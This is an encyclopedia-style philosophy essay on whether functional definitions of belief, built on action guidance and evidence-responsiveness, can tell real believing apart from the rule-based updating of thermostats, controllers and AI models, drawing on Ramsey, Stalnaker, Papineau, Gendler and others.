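# Functional definitions of belief, and whether they separate believing from routine updating

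## Belief and functional definition

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. The word is broader there than in everyday English, where "I believe" often signals faith or doubt. People believe, for example, that they have heads and that a mug is on the desk. Many philosophers define belief functionally, as an attitude that guides action and changes with evidence. But quite simple devices have states that seem to do both, and most people would hesitate to call those devices believers.

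Three systems might respond when a room gets cold at night. The first is a thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends as the air cools, closes a circuit and starts the furnace. The second is a trained controller, such as a small neural network that has learned by trial and error which settings keep the room comfortable for the least fuel. It takes in the temperature and the hour, some numbers inside it change, and it starts the furnace, perhaps half an hour earlier than the thermostat would. The third is a person, who shivers, comes to believe that the room is cold, and turns the dial.

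In each case a drop in temperature changes an inner state, and the changed state leads to heat. The question is what the person has that the thermostat lacks, and whether the controller has it too. The person can do much more with the state. She can say that the room is cold, worry about the pipes, or notice that nobody else is shivering and wonder whether she has a fever. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether these abilities are part of believing or only things that sophisticated believers can also do.

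### Content and credence

The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so, usually given by a "that" clause. The belief that the room is cold is true if the room is cold and false if it isn't. Other attitudes can have the same content, as when one tenant believes that the boiler is broken and another only fears it. A definition of belief therefore has to distinguish believing from other attitudes with the same content. What gives a state its content is a separate question, for instance why the bend in the strip would be about the air in the room and not just about the strip.

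At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. The belief is "occurrent" while he is thinking about it and "dispositional", or standing, the rest of the time. So the fact that no process is currently reading a machine's stored record does not by itself rule out the record as a belief.

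Beliefs also seem to come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, represented by a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One common way to measure credence is with a bet. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open, so her credence is 0.75. How credence relates to plain belief is unsettled. A person with one ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open. The same person may flatly believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

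### Defining a state by its role

Functionalists hold that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in a system, not on its material or inner make-up. Similarly, a hard drive can be plastic or steel and can work by magnetism or lasers, as long as it stores what the computer sends and returns it on request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that a silicon-based Martian or an android could therefore share human mental states if its inner states played the same roles. A functionalist therefore cannot deny that the thermostat has beliefs just because it is made of metal.

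The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides a belief's functional role into input conditions, output conditions and internal conditions. On the input side, evidence of rain, such as drops on the window, a noise on the roof or a friend who comes in wet, typically produces the belief that it is raining. On the output side, the belief typically makes a person behave in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were raining, such as taking an umbrella. Internally, she takes the belief as given when she reasons, so if she also believes that rain cancels the match, she will tend to conclude that the match is off.

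The output condition is harder to state than it looks, because no behaviour follows from a belief by itself. Someone who enjoys singing in the rain may believe that it is raining and leave the umbrella at home. Behaviourists, who tried to define mental states purely by dispositions to behave, had no good answer to this. Functionalists answer by defining beliefs and desires together. David Lewis worked out the standard method in 1972, from a technique of Frank Ramsey's: write down a theory of how the states interact, replace each mental term with a variable, and state that something fits the pattern. For rain, a drastically short version would be:

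∃x ∃y (rain falling nearby tends to cause x, and x together with y tends to cause umbrella-carrying)

Here x replaces "the belief that it is raining" and y replaces "the desire to stay dry". The definition no longer contains any mental words, so it isn't circular. But a theory this short is far too permissive. A thermostat fits it, with cold air in place of the rain, the dial setting as y, and the furnace in place of the umbrella. Whether a system counts as having beliefs therefore depends heavily on how much of the role the definition includes.

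Philosophers have often written in rather little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many endorse functionalism about belief without even sketching the relations involved, and it collects four that recur:

- Thinking through premises one already accepts typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them.
- Attending to something in good viewing conditions typically causes true beliefs about how it looks.
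- Believing that an action would bring about something one wants typically causes an intention to act.
- Believing something typically leads one to assert it, when conditions favour sincerity.

Brian Loar did spell out the relations in 1981, emphasizing perception and intention. These are close to the two roles in the popular definition. The thermostat has at least a crude analogue of each, but none of inference or assertion.

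### What fills the role

A description of what a belief does leaves open what performs that function. Philosophers have three main accounts of what performs it, and under each one, an investigator would look in a different place to find out whether a machine has beliefs.

Representationalists think that a belief involves an item inside the mind that stands for the content and that the rest of the system uses in the right way. Jerry Fodor took these items to be sentences in an inner language of thought, while Fred Dretske took them to be states with the function of tracking some feature of the world. A representationalist will therefore want to examine a system's internal workings. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether language models' behaviour is partly driven by representation-based processing of the kind found in biological cognition, or whether it is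 all memorization and table look-up. A look-up table might answer questions about rain well without containing anything that represents rain. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four tests for whether an inner state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence with other such states, uniformity across domains, and use in producing output. The thermostat's strip would do fairly well on accuracy and use, but it has no other such states to cohere with and operates in only one domain.

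Dispositionalists hold that whether a system has beliefs depends on the pattern of what it does and would do. Suppose an alien, Rudolfo, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head, and dispositionalists think this is correct. On Robert Stalnaker's version, a person believes that it is raining if she is inclined to act in ways that would generally get her what she wants if it were raining and her other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on a view like this, even a simple reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns from reward which actions to take) could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. By that standard, the trained controller could have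 beliefs too.

Schwitzgebel sets a stricter standard for belief than some other dispositionalists. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* compares beliefs to personality traits, which are also patterns rather than parts, but includes dispositions to conscious experience in the pattern. A machine with no experience would therefore be at best an in-between case. Schwitzgebel expects people to need a word for what such machines have, and offers "belief*" for the pattern without the experience. His example is a nursing robot that keeps track of where a patient's pills are. If someone secretly moves them, the robot will roll to the old drawer, tell others that the pills are there, and ask who moved them when it finds them missing. It would be hard to describe this behavior without saying that the robot believed* the pills were in the drawer.

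Interpretationists decide whether a system has beliefs by asking whether treating it as a rational agent makes sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, held that a system has beliefs when its behaviour is hard to predict from its physics or design but follows a fairly simple pattern once we attribute beliefs and desires to it. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would qualify. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the requirement that behaviour be hard to predict from physics or design, some versions of interpretationism would count thermometers as believers.

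Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made the interpretationist idea measurable. They gave language models 16 different questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. From some of a model's answers about a case, they inferred a single number, which they treated as a credence and used to predict the other answers. The predictions ranked the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence that the capable models have beliefs about such cases. A representationalist can accept these results and still ask what inside the model represents this credence.

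All three accounts are compatible with some form of functionalism, but the choice among them can change the functional role that defines belief. A strict dispositionalist defines belief only by its effects, and so drops the half of the popular definition that concerns its causes. On this view, evidence still usually causes beliefs, but that is not part of what makes them beliefs.

### The dual-role definition

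Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, describes the mainstream picture: evidence makes people form and revise their beliefs, and beliefs in turn feed inference and guide action. The dual-role definition keeps the two ends of this. A state of a system is a belief that p if and only if

1. it makes the system act in ways that would serve its goals if p were true (action guidance), and
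2. it has the tendency, or the capacity, to change when evidence for or against p arrives (evidence-responsiveness).

This definition has no separate clause for inference, though many philosophers would add one. It also matters whether the definition requires a tendency to respond to evidence or only a capacity to do so. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores defends only the capacity, because distraction, social pressure or a wish to go on believing can keep people from exercising it. On her version, a person who dismisses good evidence may still have a belief, whereas on a version that requires a strong tendency, they might not.

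The definition has trouble separating belief from routine updating, in which a fixed rule changes a system's internal state in response to input, whether or not the system believes anything. In a spreadsheet with a doubling rule, typing 4 into one cell makes 8 appear in the next, but nobody supposes that the spreadsheet has changed a belief. A program that revises probabilities by Bayes' rule follows a much more interesting rule, but that rule is also fixed.

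A functionalist can't easily say that believers do something other than follow rules. Hilary Putnam's early functionalism modelled a mind as a machine with a table of instructions of the form "if in state S and given input I, go to state S′ and produce output O". If that model is even roughly right, human changes of mind are routine updating too. The term "routine updating" is therefore neutral. It leaves open that some routine updating is also belief revision, and what sets those cases apart still needs explaining.

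The definition raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether each clause is necessary, so that a state must both guide action and respond to evidence to count as a belief. Doubts about this come mostly from human cases, since people have stubborn beliefs that resist evidence and idle ones that don't guide action. Bergamaschi Ganapini calls those who keep the clauses as requirements Traditionalists and those who drop them Revisionists. The second question is whether the two clauses together are sufficient. Doubts about this come from thermostats and similar devices, and also from some human cases. A child pretending to be an elephant, for example, acts on what he imagines and may revise it as the game goes on. The answers to the two questions are independent. Someone who denies that a thermostat has beliefs can still hold that every belief responds to evidence, and can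 say that the thermostat lacks some third feature that belief requires.

Whether a case like the thermostat refutes the definition depends on what the definition was for. Marcus (2025) notes in *"Belief" and Belief* that people use the word "belief" for everything from fully conscious rational states to "the fanciful states of alarm clocks", and he asks which of these a theory has to account for. A philosopher who wants to capture all of them will accept that the thermostat has beliefs, while one who is interested only in the conscious, rational kind will take the case as a refutation.

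How belief is defined can matter in practice. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023), a philosopher and a machine learning scientist, want to extend to machines the idea that one can wrong a person simply by what one believes about her. This requires a notion of belief that covers both humans and AI, so they adopt a "broadly functionalist and dispositionalist" one, on which beliefs may be credences or all-or-nothing. Its main requirement is a disposition to reason and act in ways rationally consistent with a proposition, on the assumption that it is true. They more tentatively add a disposition to associate properties with things that appear together in sensory input. The two don't quite agree on what an AI belief is. One reports that people in machine learning tend to think of beliefs as probability distributions; the other suspects that this describes only the structure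 of a belief and asks what the distribution is about.

The paper's central example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. It gave an 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a White man with two armed robberies and an attempted third. If the score is a belief, perhaps it wronged Borden before anyone acted on it. One author finds this intuitive, but the other does not if nobody ever learns of the score or acts on it. It isn't obvious that COMPAS meets even the paper's own main requirement, because the program produces a number and a judge does the acting.

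Ma and Valton allow that current systems may lack the kind of agency that believers need, and are willing to speak of "belief-like states" instead, expecting to lose little by the change. That expectation seems hasty, at least for the claim about wronging. If a person can wrong another merely by believing something, it is presumably because of what believing is, and a state that only resembles belief may not share the feature that makes the belief wrong someone.

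## Belief as a guide to action

The idea that beliefs guide action owes most to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in 1930. His papers came out as *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931). Two of his images for belief are still in use.

In 1927, Ramsey gave the example of a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes such caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them for this reason. Ramsey suggested that the avoidance counts as a belief about poison because it is useful to the chicken if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. More generally, any set of actions that is useful if and only if p might be called a belief that p. He offered this account only for beliefs of the chicken's kind. He was more interested in beliefs that people put into words, which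 he thought also involve a feeling of conviction.

The other image dates from 1929, when Ramsey described an ordinary belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". A map doesn't determine where the traveller is going, so a belief that works like a map guides action only in combination with something that supplies a destination. Ramsey restricted the image to particular beliefs. The belief that all men are mortal covers endlessly many cases, and nobody can steer by an infinite map, so he treated general beliefs as habits of forming particular ones. David Armstrong kept this division in the conclusion of *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), where particular beliefs map reality and general beliefs are dispositions to extend the map. He added that the map's basic elements represent the things they do because they arise from the believer's capacities to act selectively towards things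 of that sort.

Bertrand Russell had objected to defining belief by its effects because most beliefs never lead to any action. Ramsey replied in 1926 that the relevant effects are those a belief would have in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. He also doubted that the strength of a belief could be the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted.

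### Defining belief and desire together

Stalnaker defines both belief and desire in *Inquiry* (1984). Someone believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would generally satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. She desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would generally bring P about if her beliefs were true. Stanley quotes both definitions in full in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*.

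Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other. Lewis's method avoids a vicious circle by replacing both terms with variables and defining the two states together. Even so, behaviour can test a claim about what someone believes only in combination with a claim about what they want. Stalnaker thought more was needed to settle what a belief is about, so he added an account of how beliefs are caused.

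A version for uncertain agents replaces "generally satisfy" with an expected value. In *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998), Pettit describes it as the view that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in the way that, other things being equal, maximises the expected satisfaction of one's desires. Ramsey had already shown how this might let us measure belief with a number, using an example that also shows how belief and desire can trade off.

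A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is probably right, and then sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. How far out of his way will he go to ask? Let p be his credence that he is on the right road, r the value to him of reaching the right place, w the value of ending up at the wrong one, and f(x) the cost of walking a distance x to ask. If he doesn't ask, he can expect pr + (1 − p)w. If he asks, he gets r − f(x). So asking pays as long as f(x) is less than (1 − p)(r − w). If d is the greatest distance he would walk, then

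p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w)

Suppose the longest walk he would make has a disutility of 15 units, and the right place is worth 60 units more to him than the wrong one. His credence is then 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. If the right place is worth 150 units more, the same walk implies a credence of 0.9. An observer who sees only the walk therefore can't tell whether the traveller is fairly doubtful and has a modest interest in arriving, or is confident and badly wants to get there.

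Other choices can separate the two. If the traveller learned that he was definitely on the wrong road, the first man would put up with a walk whose disadvantage was as high as 60, and the second with one as high as 150. But this test assumes that we already know he is certain, which is again a fact about his beliefs. Ramsey avoided this problem by finding one credence that can be identified without knowing how much anything is worth. Suppose that someone would rather have ten pounds than nothing, and doesn't mind whether he wins it on heads or on tails. Then, provided he has no interest in the coin for its own sake, his credence in heads must be one half, however much he values the money. We can then use his choices between gambles on the coin to work out the relative values of other outcomes, and use those values to work out his other credences.

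So far fewer combinations of belief and desire can explain a whole pattern of choices than can explain a single act. The method assumes that people act to maximise expected value. Ramsey knew that psychologists had abandoned the theory behind this assumption, but he defended it as a useful approximation, like Newtonian mechanics, which is useful although false. If a creature's choices don't even roughly maximise expected value, the numbers the method assigns to its beliefs and desires may mean very little.

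In *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), David Papineau discusses another kind of trade-off that no amount of choice behaviour removes. Suppose a woman goes to the cupboard because she wants tea and believes there is tea there. If we replace tea with coffee in all her beliefs and desires, she goes to the cupboard because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee there. She would still get what she wants if her beliefs were true. Papineau compares this to having one equation with two unknowns, because the principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires constrains the contents of her beliefs and desires jointly but doesn't determine either.

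The obvious remedy is to find an independent way to say what a desire is for. J. T. Whyte appealed partly to what makes a desire go away, since people who get tea usually stop wanting it. But *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. It helps with the milk case to require that the experience also encourage the person to do the same thing next time. Papineau objects that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate at the corner shop without coming to want visits to the shop for their own sake. This seems to miss the proposal, which requires only that he be more ready to go there the next time he wants chocolate. His own remedy is a biological account, on which a desire is for whatever result past selection favoured it for producing. Selection here includes individual learning as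 well as evolution. One can also look at causes, and ask whether she saw tea or coffee going into the cupboard. Both approaches settle the matter by something other than her present dispositions to act.

### Truth as what makes actions succeed

Papineau notes that beliefs help to explain both actions and their success. If a woman wants chocolate and believes that the corner shop sells it, that explains why she walks there, whether or not the belief is true. To explain why she comes home with chocolate, we have to add that the belief is true. Success semantics uses this second kind of explanation to define a belief's truth condition as whatever condition guarantees that the actions the belief causes will satisfy the desires behind them. Whyte developed this definition from Ramsey's chicken example in 1990, and Papineau defends a version of it. If it works, the action clause both distinguishes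 beliefs from other states and determines which belief a given state is.

Ramsey's definition improves on Stalnaker's formula by excluding content that is irrelevant to whether an action succeeds. Suppose someone takes an umbrella to stay dry. The umbrella would keep her dry if it were raining, and also if it were raining and Pluto had rings. Read literally, Stalnaker's formula therefore implies that she believes it is raining and Pluto has rings. Ramsey's "if and only if" rules this out, because the umbrella is just as useful without the rings.

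The most immediate objection is that success almost never depends on one belief alone. Suppose a commuter correctly believes her bus leaves at nine, but walks to Mill Road because she wrongly believes the stop is there. She misses the bus, although her belief about the time was true. We could say that a true belief guarantees success if the other beliefs involved are also true, but then the definition of truth contains the word "true".

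One reply, which Papineau attributes to D. H. Mellor, is to begin with cases in which a single belief causes the action. But only beliefs about means can do this, such as the commuter's belief that walking to Mill Road will get her to work. Beliefs about timetables affect action only through what they imply about means. Papineau prefers to treat all of a person's beliefs at once, like a set of simultaneous equations. The commuter also uses her belief about the time when she sets her alarm, and her belief about the stop when she gives a visitor directions. Each action sets a constraint, and the beliefs' truth conditions are the assignment that meets all the constraints together. This removes the circle but doesn't ensure that only one assignment will fit, so Papineau also needs the biological account of desire.

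Unforeseen obstacles seem to me the harder problem. The commuter may be right about the time and the stop and still not get to work, because a tree has fallen across the road. Papineau requires that the action follow validly from the person's beliefs, and hers didn't, because nothing she believed ruled out the tree. But hardly any everyday plan is valid by that standard. On a weaker version of the theory, true beliefs need only make success more likely, but with the road blocked, knowing the time of the bus doesn't improve her chances. González de Prado argues in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that ignored obstacles defeat the revised versions too, and perhaps success semantics in general. They do less damage to the dual-role definition, which can be put in terms of how a belief would *tend* to serve one's goals if true. Occasional obstacles are compatible with that tendency, but the tendency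 doesn't determine an exact truth condition.

Partial belief raises a different problem. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes Ida, whose credence in p is 0.5 and who accepts a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs nothing otherwise. Her action succeeds if p is false, yet she half believes p. Defenders answer that the content of a partial belief is what would guarantee success if she believed it fully. That answer requires us to identify the full belief that corresponds to her half-belief before we know what the half-belief is about.

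Useful false beliefs look like another counterexample to success semantics, but Papineau has a better answer here. Evolution may have disposed people facing an unavoidable fight to believe that they won't be hurt, because those who believe it don't flinch. The belief is useful even when it is false. But success semantics is about whether people get what they want. Papineau imagines a coward, Cuthbert, who would much rather stay unscratched than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, and he joins the fight and is wounded, his genes may have benefited, but he hasn't got what he wanted.

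Even without these difficulties, the action clause can't distinguish beliefs as finely as people ordinarily do. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for Venus, but an amateur astronomer may believe that Hesperus is visible in the morning and deny that Phosphorus is. Stalnaker treats the two claims as having the same content, since no possible situation makes one true and the other false. Stanley notes that this view of content also implies that there is only one mathematical truth and that everybody knows it. Stalnaker accepted the view and tried to explain away the cases, partly by distinguishing what a sentence means from what someone uses it to assert, but Stanley isn't persuaded.

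### States that guide action without being beliefs

If guiding action were sufficient for belief, everything that guides action in the right way would be a belief. Philosophers have proposed several counterexamples, and the evidence clause helps much more with some than with others.

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes believing something, a disposition to feel that it is true, from accepting it, a policy of using it as a premise in some context. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, while thinking that he did it. It isn't clear that she is a counterexample to Ramsey's definition. Arguing for his acquittal serves her professional aims whether or not he is innocent, so it doesn't meet Ramsey's condition that the action be useful if and only if he is innocent. Outside court she also acts as if he is guilty, for example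 by refusing to lend him her car.

A nurse who treats every blood sample as infected is a harder case, because her gloves protect her only if the sample is infected. But a small credence can explain why she wears them. If she thinks that one sample in a thousand is infected, and that catching the infection would be ten thousand times as bad as putting on gloves, the gloves are well worth wearing. The evidence clause would exclude her policy in any case, because she still puts the gloves on after a negative test lowers her credence.

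Requiring a belief to respond to evidence as well as guide action wouldn't exclude every acceptance. A biologist may adopt a working hypothesis, plan a year of experiments around it, and be ready to drop it if the results go against it, without ever thinking it more likely than not. Within the laboratory, her hypothesis meets both requirements. One could also require a belief to guide action for all purposes, not just one. That may be too strict, since people's ordinary convictions can also vary with the setting. Schwitzgebel describes a man, Antonio, who has all the dispositions of a believer in church on Sunday and lapses into implicit atheism on Monday.

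Acceptance may be common. *Belief and Knowledge*, a post on the Brains blog, considers a juror who reflects on the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. The post argues that in many such cases the result is an intention, a commitment to think and act from then on as if the defendant were guilty, though most people would call it a belief. If this is right, the evidence clause can't separate commitments from beliefs, because the juror's state came directly from weighing evidence.

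Pretence is easier to exclude. A child who serves mud pies does much of what would make sense if they were pies, but she doesn't eat them. One explanation is that she wants to act out a meal and has ordinary beliefs about how meals go, in which case the action clause already excludes the pretence. Others think that the imagining itself motivates her, much as a belief would. On their view the evidence clause is needed to exclude pretence, and it mostly succeeds. In Alan Leslie's tea-party experiments, an adult pretended to fill two cups and then turned one over, and two-year-olds could say which cup was now "empty". Their pretence followed events within the game, but they kept pretending even though they could see that both cups had been empty all along.

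Habit and "alief" are less clear cases. A man whose kitchen has been rewired keeps reaching for the old light switch, which would work if the switch were still there. Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" in 2008 for a related state, in which a representation, a feeling and an impulse to act occur together automatically. Her best-known example is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors step onto it because they believe it is safe, but then tremble and edge back towards the rock. Retreating would serve their goals if the glass were about to break.

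Stalnaker's formula doesn't clearly settle whether the visitor believes the glass is unsafe. Applying it means working out what would satisfy her desires if the glass were unsafe and her other beliefs were true. But one of those beliefs is that the glass is safe, so no possible situation meets the description. Gendler proposes that beliefs change with evidence, whereas aliefs change with habit. Fifty crossings might steady the visitor's knees, though reading the engineers' report won't. The man in the kitchen will likewise reach for the right switch after enough failures.

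Whether the evidence clause excludes alief and habit depends on which version we use. If a belief needs only some capacity to change when evidence arrives, as Flores holds, alief and habit may well qualify, since fifty safe crossings are fifty pieces of evidence that the glass will bear a person's weight. To exclude them, the clause would have to specify the kind of change, for example by requiring that a credible report be enough by itself to produce it.

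Schwitzgebel would put less weight on separating the two states. In *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021), he considers people who sincerely say that women and men are intellectually equal but are readier to see brilliance in a man. Gendler can say that such a person believes in equality and has a contrary alief. Schwitzgebel thinks belief is a matter of how one lives, so this person doesn't really or fully believe in equality. His reasons are mostly practical. He argues that how people treat each other matters more than what they endorse, and that letting them determine their beliefs from their own sincere statements makes flattering self-assessment too easy. This is a good argument for using the word "belief" his way, but it is weaker support for saying that the visitor on the glass only partly believes it will hold, since she walked out onto it.

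### Believing without being able to act

Some beliefs could hardly help anyone get what they want. Beliefs about the early universe have little bearing on practice, but Papineau can say, as Ramsey did about arsenic, that if someone did act on such a belief, its truth would help her succeed. The belief that there are no agents is a harder case, because if it were true, nobody could succeed by acting on it. Papineau responds that a part of this belief, the concept of an agent, gets its meaning from what it contributes to other beliefs that can guide action, and has the same meaning here.

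Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, from *Mental Reality* (1994), can't be handled in the same way. They are intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and desires, and may see dark clouds, expect rain, and hope it will hold off. But they can't behave in any way. They have never had the physiology for action and have no dispositions to behave, unlike paralysed people, in whom illness or injury has blocked something that would otherwise work.

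If Weather Watchers are possible, guiding action is not necessary for belief. One could reply that they would act on their beliefs if they had suitable bodies, just as arsenic would kill someone who ate it. But arsenic would kill because of what it is like now, whereas a Weather Watcher would first have to become a different kind of creature, and what it then did would depend on how we connected its beliefs to its new limbs. Others may deny that the story is coherent, and ask what makes the creature's inner state an expectation of rain if it isn't connected to anything the creature could do. But in the story the state is connected to other things, since it arises from the sight of clouds and leads to further thoughts, such as that the ground will soon be wet.

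A functionalist who finds the Weather Watchers example convincing can widen the action clause so that drawing inferences counts as using a belief. Relying on the evidence clause won't help, because the Weather Watchers' beliefs already respond to evidence, and a definition that requires both clauses still excludes them for failing the action clause.

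## Belief as a state that varies with evidence

The Weather Watchers' expectation of rain seems to be a belief largely because it changes with the look of the sky. But many states change with the weather, including the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and few people would call those beliefs. There are at least three ways to understand the requirement that a belief vary with evidence:

- The state changes when the system's input changes.
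- The state covaries with the fact it is about, so that the system is usually in that state when the fact holds and usually not otherwise.
- The state changes because the input supports its content.

A toy that shows a random number whenever someone shakes it changes with its input, but the number doesn't covary with anything of interest. A thermometer's mercury also changes with its input, but because it expands in warm air, its height covaries with the temperature of the room. It matches the room's temperature better than most people's judgments do, since people may find the same room warm after climbing the stairs and cool after a bath.

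Support is harder to achieve than covariation. Suppose a hypnotist has conditioned a man so that whenever he hears a certain bell, he believes his room is cold, and the bell happens to ring only when the temperature drops below 15°C. His belief changes with his input and covaries with the temperature. But he has no reason to connect the bell with the temperature, so none of his evidence supports the belief. If he had instead believed the room was cold because he saw frost on the inside of the window, his evidence would have supported the belief.

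How much this adds depends on what "because" requires. On a demanding view, he has to treat the frost as a reason to believe that the room is cold. On a weaker view, the frost's effect on his belief only has to depend on whether, as far as he can tell, the frost is a sign of cold. If he learned that someone had sprayed artificial frost on the glass, for example, it would stop affecting his belief. A thermometer does not meet even the weaker requirement. If someone holds its bulb in her hand, the mercury still rises, although the heat at the bulb is no longer evidence of the room's temperature.

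### Stalnaker's causal condition

Perfect covariation would be too much to require, since it would make false belief impossible. Stalnaker allows for error by requiring covariation only under good conditions. In a passage from *Inquiry* that Stanley quotes, he proposes that to believe that P is to be in a state that

1. under optimal conditions, one is in only if P, and
2. under optimal conditions, one is in because P, or because of something that entails P.

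He calls this relation "indication". A woman with a fever may believe that a warm room is cold, because her conditions aren't optimal.

The causal half of the proposal excludes some correlations. A barometer's needle may drop only when a storm is coming, but the storm doesn't cause the drop. Low pressure causes both, so the needle indicates low pressure and not the storm. The same requirement may also exclude ordinary beliefs about the future. If someone believes that it will rain tomorrow, tomorrow's rain didn't cause her belief, and today's clouds don't entail that it will rain. Beliefs about necessary truths, by contrast, meet the correlational half too easily. Since 2 + 2 must equal 4, any state a person could be in occurs only if 2 + 2 = 4.

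Indication also occurs where there are no minds. In Stanley's example, a tree's rings indicate its age under optimal conditions. Dretske starts his theory of belief from a similar relation and asks what else a state needs to be a belief. According to Stalnaker, an indicating state is a belief because of its connection, through desire, with action. So we can apply the causal condition to a device without assuming that it has a mind, and a great many devices will satisfy it.

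This definition is harder to apply to people than to thermometers. Stanley cites a requirement from Barry Loewer: a theory that aims to explain belief in non-mental terms must specify the optimal conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings. For a thermometer, we can say that the bulb must be dry, out of the sun, and in place for a few minutes. For a person, we can say that she must be awake and have no fever, but what she concludes also depends on her other beliefs. If she trusts a broken thermometer on the wall, she may believe that a warm room is cold. The optimal conditions therefore seem to exclude false beliefs of this sort, and then the definition of belief mentions belief.

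### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If his own list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective's list has butter on it, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs, like the detective's list, are supposed to match the world, while desires, like the shopping list, are states the world is supposed to match.

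Archer argues in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* that a belief's direction of fit is different from its responsiveness to evidence. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument, or fantasizes, that a door is shut represents it as shut, just as a believer does, but she needn't stop if it turns out to be open. Archer explains direction of fit by the inferences an attitude can enter into. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away", one can infer that Smith is away. One can't infer this from the conditional and the command "Shut the office door!" Assumptions and fantasies are like the statement in this respect, and desires are like the command. If Archer is right, direction of fit distinguishes belief from desire, but we still need the evidence clause to distinguish belief from assumption. A thermometer's reading wouldn't have a direction of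 fit in Archer's sense, because the thermometer makes no inferences.

### Smith's test

Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor of fit with a difference in functional role. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he suggested that, very roughly, a belief that p "tends to go out of existence" once the believer has a "perception with the content that not p". A desire that p usually survives such a perception and inclines the person to bring p about. For example, someone who believes there is milk in the fridge, and wants there to be, will usually lose the belief when she sees an empty shelf, but she will keep the desire and may go to the shop.

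Smith's awkward phrase "perception with the content that not p" avoids a circular definition of belief. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, point out that saying someone perceives *that* the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet. A definition of belief that used "perceives that" would therefore presuppose belief. A perception with the content that the road is wet is only an appearance, which she might dismiss as an illusion.

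But mere appearances often leave beliefs as they were. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot day still believes that the road is dry, and Sobel and Copp say that she has no tendency at all to stop believing it. They also describe Fred, who is sure it won't rain and stays sure while agreeing that the enormous black clouds make it look as if it will. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and stays sure however things appear. Desires can also fail the test. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but her loyalties depend on results, so seeing the team lose tends to destroy her desire that they win.

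Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds the example of desires that adapt to what people can get. He cites Amartya Sen's report that women in India typically rated their health higher than men rated theirs, although it was no better. Sen suggested that the women had become content with relatively poor health because they knew care was less available to them.

Smith might reply that a tendency can be present without showing itself, just as sugar is soluble even if a particular lump fails to dissolve because the water is already saturated. Law rejects this reply because of the Müller-Lyer illusion. He draws two lines on a board, checks with a metre-stick that they are equal, and adds the arrowheads that make them look unequal. He still believes they are equal, and he sees no reason to think this belief has any tendency to disappear.

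This seems too quick, because Law would probably have believed the lines were unequal if he hadn't measured them. One could therefore say that his memory of measuring blocks the tendency, much as the dissolved sugar does. It is harder to say what blocks the tendency in general. For Law it is a belief about what the metre-stick showed, and for the driver it is a belief about mirages. A definition of belief that lists such beliefs among the interfering conditions is circular again.

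Sobel and Copp present this as a dilemma. If the perception is or involves a belief, Smith's account is circular, and if the perception is a mere appearance, the account is false. One of the two ways out they consider is to require a perception that counts as evidence that not p. But the perception will affect the person's belief only if she takes it as evidence, and taking something as evidence is itself a belief. The demanding version of support is also circular. It requires a belief to change because the believer recognises that her input supports its content, so we can't use it to explain what a belief is to someone who doesn't already know.

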